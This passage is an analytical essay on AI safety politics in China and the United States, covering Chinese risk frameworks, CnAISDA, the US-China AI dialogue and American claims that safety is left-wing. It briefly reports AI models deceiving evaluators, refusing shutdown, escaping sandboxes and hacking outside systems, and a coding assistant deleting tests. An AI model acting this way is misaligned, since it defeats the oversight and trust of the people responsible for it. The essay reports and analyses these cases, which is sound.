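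Huang also co-wrote, with six others, the clearest early Chinese statement of the problem. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) warned that humanity might face serious danger once AGI arrived. It traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines with a consciousness of their own that people could not control. It proposed judging a system by its abilities, motivations and behaviour.

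Their remedies depended on the stage of the work. During research, scientists should test the underlying theory, make models interpretable, agree on technical standards and strictly limit the system's most basic values. Once people start to use AGI, they should prevent problems caused by humans, select the system's motivations and give it human values. "Motivation selection" is a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The idea is that a machine cleverer than its makers may escape any controls they impose, so they should give it goals that don't lead it to try. Wang Huanchao and Zhao Tingyang later objected to giving AGI human values.

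The paper came from within China's AI establishment. Gao Wen, the last of its seven authors, had lectured to the Politburo at its 2018 study session, and Huang led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre. The paper appeared in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which also funded the work through a consulting project on AI strategy. The project's title contains the phrase *zizhu kekong*, so the programme that funded this paper on uncontrollable machines was at least partly about foreign suppliers.

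Lao Mein argued in 2023 that Chinese officials listen to Chinese experts, and that those experts showed little worry about AI. Two years earlier, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo had published a paper warning about AGI. This one paper shows that the worry had reached the kind of expert the leadership listens to, though not that the leadership shared it.

Later statements were blunter. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Foreign guests also attend that conference, but Yao was speaking in China to Chinese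 officials and companies, which counts against the idea that such warnings are meant only for foreigners. He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements about existential risk.

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, signed two of those statements. He was also a co-author, with Yao, of a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might lead to human extinction, and had signed the one-sentence extinction statement that May. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work in 2019 on a set of principles that included making AI safe and controllable.

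It would be hard to call any of these people baizuo. They are Chinese, most of them are close to the state, and they talk about everyone's survival, including their own. If the main obstacle to AI safety in China were objections to the kind of people who raise it, people like Yao and Xue should have largely removed that obstacle.

### China at Bletchley

The British government invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections at home. China signed the summit's declaration along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and Britain. The signatories agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not.

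The declaration imposed no obligations, so China gave up little by signing it. China had also launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks earlier and had good reason to want a part in international talks. The summit probably mattered more because Britain and the United States used it to announce the first government AI safety institutes. These gave Chinese scientists a model to copy and let them argue at home that other countries had an institute while China had nobody to send to the meetings.

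The summit also led to an International AI Safety Report under the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi joined its advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua served as a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI joined the writing team.

In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders included an AI safety supervision system among their goals for the next five years. They didn't specify which risks it should address, but they listed it near pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu Province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of large general-purpose models. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become China's AI safety institute, and some websites already claimed to represent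 it.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The winner was a coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Singer and colleagues point out that a coalition spared the government from picking one favourite. Yao and Xue are among CnAISDA's leading figures, and it uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number.

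The English name puts safety before development, but the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), reverses the order. One of the more surprising members is an institute of the industry ministry that mostly supports industrial development and has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to balance the safety specialists.

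CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes. The British institute tests powerful models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. CnAISDA does not appear to have been set up for such work, although some of its members test models independently. But it took up the catastrophic risks that had motivated the first institutes, while several governments were losing interest in them. France and India had launched their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

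In December 2024, Chinese AI developers also agreed to voluntary safety commitments. They have been slow to publish safety evaluations, at least by Anthropic's count. Anthropic is a competitor, but any of these companies could answer its count by publishing an evaluation.

### Loss of control in official documents

In 2021, China's science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to be "always under human control". Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that wrote them. The binding rules issued over the next two years, including the 2023 rules on generative AI, were mainly about political content.

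The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes changes to the wording of TC260's frameworks, which the internet regulator oversees. In the first edition, of September 2024, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. In the second, a year later, they added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. An expert explained on the regulator's website that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

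A Western alignment researcher would recognise nearly all of this. English-language accounts of how an AI system might escape routinely describe it copying itself and acquiring resources, and the leap in intelligence is close to what Bostrom called a fast takeoff. These ideas evidently spread to China, where officials classed them under anquan without objecting to their origin.

The third edition deals more with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026) ("China's chilling warning about AI risk"), notes that the drafters discuss real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused commands to shut down. Their advice on agents resembles a company's procedures for staff. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its riskier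 actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. These are fairly modest measures against an AI that seeks power, but they would have been useful against agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July.

The frameworks are recommendations, but Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that rules with more force have begun to follow. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour, and said that users should keep the final decision. The government is also drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of agents, which Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said would be the world's first.

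Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", which is nearly word for word what Xue's committee wrote in an advisory document in 2021. The match doesn't prove that Xue persuaded him, since politicians repeat stock phrases for many reasons. But Singer and colleagues had already suspected from an earlier Xi speech that CnAISDA's experts were influencing the leadership.

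Officials also know that Chinese models can misbehave. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round a sandbox, or sealed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the internet regulator called for special vigilance over advanced models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside them. Wang may have been thinking mostly of OpenAI's agents, which had done this, but the warning also fits Kimi K3.

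### The size of the field

Lao Mein's 2023 guess of 10 to 20 people may have been about right for full-time specialists, but it was a poor guide to how many influential people in China took the problem seriously. The 2021 paper had seven authors. Adding Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin, Tse and Ng gives 14 people with a public record on the subject, counting only those named here. Most of them had other main jobs, so they would not count as full-time specialists.

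Lao Mein knew of one technical safety group, which one man funded from his savings. Singer and colleagues describe an uptick in Chinese safety research by 2023, including a long survey of alignment methods from Peking University. Chinese scientists also built SALAD-Bench, which tests whether a language model will help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation. By mid-2025 CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had all done substantial work on testing models for safety, and a Beijing city institute under Zeng Yi appeared to be doing the same. Including Peking University, that makes five organisations, all with public backing.

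The larger numbers are less informative. OhmyNews reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies helped to draft the third framework, but many of the people involved must be cybersecurity specialists who have never worked on alignment. Five organisations is also few for a country with at least 13 leading AI laboratories, and Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of some Chinese evaluations is unclear. Lao Mein's estimate is therefore out of date, but the field could still be small compared with the industry it is supposed to watch, even if it has grown several times over.

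### Diplomacy, growth and content control

Singer and colleagues believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are sincere, but they doubt that the government is, or at least think it supports the association mainly because it wants a role in international affairs. CnAISDA's design fits this view. It started in Paris, and a few months later it still had no formal secretariat. A government that wanted to know whether its companies' models were dangerous would have given the association testers and the power to demand access to those models.

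Diplomacy can't explain all of China's work on AI safety, though. The ethical norms came out two years before any foreign safety institutes existed. The rules of May 2026 are addressed to Chinese developers, and they contain detailed requirements for interrupting an agent that China wouldn't need just to look responsible at a summit. Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by whether concrete commitments followed. Since they wrote, a second framework, the rules on agents and a draft compulsory standard have all appeared, which is more than a purely diplomatic exercise would have produced.

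The charge that growth comes first is true, as officials admit. TC260's principles begin by giving development and safety equal weight, then name innovation as the first priority. Regulators softened the 2023 rules on generative AI between the draft and the final version, when the leadership wanted to revive the economy after the pandemic. Soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, its chief executive met both the premier and Xi.

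A government can put growth first and still worry about AI safety. Most governments with an AI industry have the same order of priorities, and Donald Trump's is if anything more explicit about it. A decision to delay a valuable Chinese model because it might escape control, rather than because of what it says about the Party, would show that the concern is real. The compulsory standard for agents could be the first rule to force that choice, if the final version sets limits that a successful product might fail to meet.

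The sceptics' strongest argument concerns the meaning of anquan. OhmyNews lists risks that it says appear in the new framework but not in American documents, including illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. The framework also classes foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies, and its principles of trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides. An official who says that China takes AI anquan seriously could have any of these concerns in mind. Testing is similarly broad, since Chinese evaluators look for answers that harm the country's image as well as for help with dangerous chemicals.

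Enforcement is also uneven. Political testing of chatbots is compulsory and detailed, but the system for handling other dangers is incomplete. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the new framework's priorities, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said that China urgently needed regular specialist testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Another expert in the report described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. That would be a serious regime, but Wang's remark suggests that much of it has yet to be built.

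Money and staff are harder to judge. The state funds some of this work, since the Chinese Academy of Engineering paid for the 2021 paper and public institutions run most of the testing. But the sums could be trivial compared with what China spends on making AI more capable, and outsiders can't tell without seeing the budgets. Wang Huanchao's proposal that companies publish their spending on alignment would help, and it would be equally useful for governments to publish theirs.

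The evidence suggests that senior Chinese scientists are really worried about losing control of AI, and that this concern has entered official policy through their influence, or at least in their words. But officials enforce their rules on political content far more thoroughly. Tse, whose job is to promote the field, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised", which seems right, at least for experts.

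### The AI dialogue with the United States

China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI that month, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. Both are economic officials, which fits the view that AI safety has become something to bargain with, but the trade negotiations were also the channel the two countries already had.

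At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two sides announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The two sides couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House called a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Otherwise the texts are almost identical, including the promise to discuss "risks and benefits", although the Americans wanted the next meeting "by" November and the Chinese "in" November.

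The "superintelligence" in the American name means AI in general, which is how Trump's officials use the word. Bostrom used it for a machine far cleverer than any human, but Trump adopted it because he dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the State Council's text keeps "artificial intelligence". The American wording therefore does not show that China promised to discuss machines that surpass humanity.

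Chinese statements after the visit kept to the theme of control. On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors that the two countries shared a responsibility to keep AI under human control and should discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent was more specific on 10 November, saying in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

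Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Xinhua's account, in which Xi asked that the two countries work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had gone further and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

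That would be the most important result of the talks so far, but the evidence for it is Bessent's word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in a written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. An army under pressure might have a human merely approve whatever the machine recommends, so an agreement would have to specify which decisions people must make. On his visit to Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he said that the technology needed watching.

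Five days later the Chinese business magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), which argued that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This goes further than Bessent's exchange of testing methods, because the governments would have to compare obligations, and China would have to explain which of its tests check for loss of control and which check for political content. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report on the preparations, the two sides set the next round for 27 November and were again organising it through the trade talks.

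## The view in the United States that AI safety is left-wing

On 14 September 2026, Donald Trump wrote on social media that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. The same day, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its framework, which put that fear into official guidance. Five days later, Trump blamed the hoax on "Radical Left Dumocrats". Outlook India's *Trump Announces AI Force, Says He Will Soon Name An 'AI Czar'* reports that he listed it with global warming, his two impeachments and "Transgender for Everyone".

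The association with the left is fairly recent. Many of the people who started the alignment field with Eliezer Yudkowsky were libertarians, and the conservative investor Peter Thiel was an early donor to his institute. AE Studio, a Californian software consultancy that also researches alignment, called the party divide "relatively new" in November 2024. Its post *Making a conservative case for alignment* notes that five Democrats and no Republicans had recently signed a letter to OpenAI about its safety procedures. AE Studio suspected that both parties would have supported such a letter six to eight months earlier.

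### One word for several problems

Before chatbots became popular, researchers had two largely separate worries about AI. Some studied harm that software was already doing, such as face recognition that misidentified black people more often than white people. Others worried about future systems that nobody could control. AI companies put both under "safety", along with the risk that a product might say something offensive. Many conservatives resented the "trust and safety" departments that already moderated posts at social media companies.

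The companies also used the same training methods for all of these problems. In RLHF, a human rater can mark down both a recipe for a nerve agent and an ethnic joke, and the model learns to avoid both. Many more users ask for the joke than for the recipe, so the part of AI safety that most people saw was chatbots avoiding offensive remarks.

Democratic politicians also combined AI safety with concerns about discrimination and other everyday harms. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and told agencies to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The next month, during the week of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it wasn't "existential" for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Combining these concerns was a way to build a coalition,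 but it gave anyone who disliked one part of the programme a reason to oppose all of it. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI, and Trump did so soon after he returned to office.

Critics' most memorable example came from Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users asked it for pictures of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and got people of the wrong race or sex. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The company said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense.

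If that is what happened, Gemini was misaligned in the narrow sense that it did something its designers had not intended. Critics were more interested in the fact that someone at Google had deliberately decided pictures should be diverse and had not told users, which is a fair complaint about value alignment. Both explanations can be true, but the political one was easier to remember. Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* quotes the activist Christopher Rufo, who was still using "black George Washington" as shorthand in July 2025.

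Studies also found more systematic evidence of a political slant. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes tests in which language models filled in political quizzes and mostly came out as left-libertarian. It also reports an early 2024 experiment in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people discuss politics with several models. Afterwards, people of every political orientation were more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, but they had asked them to include their "own subjective thoughts", which a chatbot might not normally volunteer.

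Stray adds that the shift doesn't by itself prove bias, because good arguments should change people's minds. A Republican would still have had reason to worry, since two points is more than Trump's lead in the popular vote that November.

### The field's political make-up

AE Studio had surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists earlier in 2024, and more than 98 per cent of them did not identify as conservative. This is good evidence that the field had very few conservatives, but weaker evidence that it was left-wing, because the 98 per cent could include libertarians, moderates and people who avoid political labels. The figure also combines alignment researchers with effective altruists who work on other things.

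AI safety's best-known donors strengthened the impression that it is left-wing. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation was for many years the field's largest funder, has given tens of millions of dollars to Democratic campaigns. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the Democrats' biggest donors in 2022, though he later said he had secretly given about as much to Republicans.

All of this affected who delivered the warning about AI, but not whether AI is dangerous. A Republican congressional aide in 2024 was very unlikely to hear about the risk of losing control of AI from another conservative. Lao Mein had described much the same problem in China, where he thought the wrong people were making the case for AI safety.

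### The critics' case

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump in 2024, made the most complete case in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is a computer program that people build, own and control, and so has no wish to kill anyone. He compared the campaign for AI regulation to the one for Prohibition, which had "Baptists", who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, and "bootleggers", who stood to profit from a ban. In his comparison, the Baptists are researchers who believe in doom with the fervour of a cult, and the bootleggers are executives who want rules that keep out competitors.

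Andreessen had a different complaint about alignment. He thought the people who feared death by AI had lost control of the term "alignment" to people who feared hate speech and misinformation. In his view, this second group came from a narrow coastal elite and wanted to impose its morality on everyone else through AI, as it had through social media moderation. Wang Huanchao's complaint about "value ghostwriting" is similar.

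In October 2023, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* grouped concerns about online speech with concerns about loss of control, treating "existential risk", "sustainability" and "trust and safety" as names for one long campaign against technology. His argument about speech is reasonable, but it has no bearing on loss of control. A program also doesn't need wishes to do harm. For example, a coding assistant that deletes the tests has none.

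David Sacks, another investor, was Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators through "fear-mongering", and of using Democratic states such as California to introduce "woke AI" indirectly. He was making two of the four complaints, about motive and about values. The two are compatible, because a company could both profit from rules and agree with them.

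Sacks sounded milder a year later. He told CBS News that fears of AI threatening humanity were overblown but that some caution was warranted (*Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). He also said he would support companies that slowed down because their own unreleased models scared them (Los Angeles Times, *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, 2026). He objects to compulsion, as a libertarian would, and someone with that view could welcome any amount of safety research that companies choose to pay for.

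Vice President JD Vance made this argument at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the best in the world, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure workers benefit. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

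Like China's "industrial party" posters, Vance contrasted people who build with people who fret. This is probably the nearest that a senior American official has come to the baizuo charge against AI safety. He qualified it by saying that not "all concerns about safety go out the window", a remark that Hodges (2025) notes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving conservative commentary.

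### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order that turned the complaint about values into purchasing rules. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) gives three examples of what he wanted to stop. The first is evidently Gemini's historical pictures, though the order names no model. The second is a model that would not celebrate the achievements of white people, and the third is a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI", borrowing the AI safety movement's strongest phrase for a different purpose.

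Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

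The order requires less than its title suggests. A company can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid asking for the model's weights. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model. Trump did not regulate private sales, and wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to do so.

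The Chinese rules, by contrast, cover every public chatbot, but both governments have told companies which values a model should express. Trump's order is therefore a demand for value alignment, and it contains nothing against safety work on weapons or loss of control.

The order's greatest weakness is its account of how to recognise neutrality. DEI is the only ideology it names, so agencies have little guidance on a model that leans the other way. Stray offers a definition of neutrality that officials could measure. People on each side of a dispute read an answer and say whether it fairly includes their view among others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that is equal across all sides. If 80 per cent of one side and 20 per cent of the other approve of one answer, while half of each side approve of a second, Stray would choose the second.

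Stray's method requires someone to decide which positions count as sides, because otherwise a model would have to give flat-earthers equal treatment. On a subject as bitter as the war in Gaza, he thinks even the best available answer might satisfy only 20 per cent of each side. Stray works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, one of the older academic centres for AI safety, so at least some people in the field take the conservative complaint about bias seriously enough to research it.

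### The institutes drop "safety"

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. It said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

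The timing suggests that the British government wanted to please the American one, though "security" also described much of what the British institute already did. Both bodies kept testing models for dangerous abilities. The American centre produced the jailbreaking figures for DeepSeek that Anthropic later cited, and the British institute found Kimi K3 getting round its sandbox. Officials had apparently decided that the word "safety" was a liability but that the work could continue under another name. Chinese officials never faced this choice because anquan means both "safety" and "security".

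### Washington's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's quarrel with the administration escalated in February 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

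One limit concerned government surveillance, which many conservatives also dislike, and the other concerned how far anyone could trust the model with weapons without a human in charge. Neither had anything to do with diversity or offensive language, but American officials were by then using "woke" as flexibly as Zhihu users use baizuo. The government had a serious argument that elected officials, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use a legal tool, but it could have made that argument without the word "woke".

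The hostility extended to effective altruism. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted a graphic promising "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to the Los Angeles Times. The contrast implies that effective altruists care too little about their own country, which is close to Tucker Carlson's use of baizuo for self-hating Americans. Meanwhile, Chinese state media were attacking Anthropic as an instrument of American power. The two criticisms are hard to reconcile, but China could cite Anthropic's support for chip controls, and the United States could cite the company's refusal to lift the limits on Claude.

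### The conservative case for alignment

AE Studio wrote its post just after Trump's election victory, for alignment researchers who would have to deal with a Republican government. It argued that keeping AI from taking power from humanity is "conservative in the most fundamental sense", because conservatives want to preserve what civilisation has built. It also appealed to national interest, arguing that an AI system nobody controls would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would, so building advanced AI first is worth little unless the system stays under American control.

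The argument that probably mattered most to Republicans was that alignment need not slow anything down. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe its "alignment tax". AE Studio hoped for negative taxes, methods that would make a system more capable as well as safer. Companies would adopt such methods out of self-interest, without a regulator forcing them to. AE Studio was fairly sure that the new government would not tolerate a large positive tax, so its case depends heavily on someone finding these methods.

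Staff had tried these arguments on congressional aides, members of the House's AI task force and think-tank researchers. They reported that patiently explaining how little anyone understands about the inside of a model led to "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments. Some lawmakers liked the idea of a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The post advised sending real conservatives, not people pretending to be conservative.

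This testimony is encouraging, but AE Studio gave no names or numbers, and it admitted that it does the neglected kinds of research it recommended. It was also too hopeful about Trump. It cited his remark that "super duper AI" was frightening and judged that he probably sympathised with the basic concern, but less than two years later he was calling it a hoax.

A reader who commented on the post thought some proposals for international agreements sounded as if everyone would "just get along", and called them less "Dem-coded" than "naive-coded". The reader wanted supporters to study Cold War arms control and show how a deal would serve American interests. Another reader replied with a comic dialogue about two men playing chicken in racing cars. A bystander called Simplicio keeps telling one driver that they could both simply stop, and the driver pities him for being naive. Zhihu's critics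 of the white left would recognise the first reader's complaint, and the dialogue is a fair reply because an idea can sound naive and still be correct.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri came to AI safety through distrust of the technology companies and the billionaires who own them, and have little interest in reassuring investors. In October 2025 Bannon signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In September 2026, at a conference in Washington, he took positions that overlapped with those of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and called the moment "a hinge in history", according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*.

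Hawley told a conference of nationalist conservatives in September 2025 that Americanism could not coexist with transhumanism, the hope of using technology to move beyond the human condition. He was criticizing the people who build AI, though the Defense Department later used "Americanism" against the people who warn about it. In the month of the speech, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory government testing of the most advanced AI systems. A year later he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

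The populists are harder for Sacks and Andreessen to dismiss than AE Studio's researchers are. Bannon is clearly not a coastal progressive, and his concern is for ordinary Americans against a rich elite, not the cosmopolitan compassion that people mock in the baizuo. But the populists may be less useful to alignment researchers, since a politician who wants to stop an industry doesn't necessarily want to fund its safety research.

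### Trump and his party in autumn 2026

Trump's posts of 14 September followed Amodei's call to slow down. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'* quotes his claim that the people warning about AI were "the same people" who had warned about climate change.

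This is a clear example of political coding, because Trump told his followers which side the warnings came from and gave them no argument about machines. His description was odd, since the people involved included Elon Musk. House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a more moderate interpretation, saying that by "hoax" the president meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years" (quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). Most safety researchers would accept that prediction as at least possible.

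Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, acknowledged that rogue AI was a risk but thought it a "far bigger risk" that a hostile power might have better AI than America does, according to Gulf News' *Trump administration reluctant to slow AI, Democrats see urgent need*. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes some Republicans in Congress who trust the technology but distrust the largest AI companies, and think the companies' warnings are a way to make money. Chinese critics of "doom marketing" make the same accusation, which doesn't depend on being left-wing or right-wing in either country.

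Many Republicans didn't follow Trump. More than a dozen of the party's lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, as Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports. John Thune, the party's Senate leader, was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, called for slower AI development while the government prepared safeguards, according to Salon's *Trump thinks AI needs its own "Force" now* (2026).

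Rogers also wanted a one-year halt to new data centres in his state, an issue that is easy to confuse with AI safety. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites a poll from that month in which 47 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres. The figure contradicts Trump's claim that only Democrats object to AI, but people who dislike data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and may never have thought about losing control of AI.

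### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also agreed to meet regularly to improve "the safety of their systems". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

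Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* gives two further details from the text. Independent auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will try to ensure that their systems don't hack into others "in unintended ways". The first detail is close to the narrow definition of alignment. Trump had therefore signed up to alignment audits alongside Amodei, whom he had mocked two weeks earlier for pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

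Nobody can force the companies to keep these promises, and the accord may have been meant partly to make binding rules look unnecessary. But a Republican president issued it, which makes it harder for his supporters to treat audits as a left-wing idea. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead, and its duties include consulting consumers, religious organisations and the companies. The conservative site RedState covered its first meeting in Christoph (2026), *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, under a headline about the challenge of reining in AI "Without Kneecapping US Advantage". A headline is slight evidence, but the writer evidently expected conservative readers to accept that AI needs some restraint.

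### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. She is an original sponsor of a House bill for such a ban, and Sanders has introduced a matching bill in the Senate. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and generally cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nobody could train or modify such a system until the department had a full staff and safety rules. Some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

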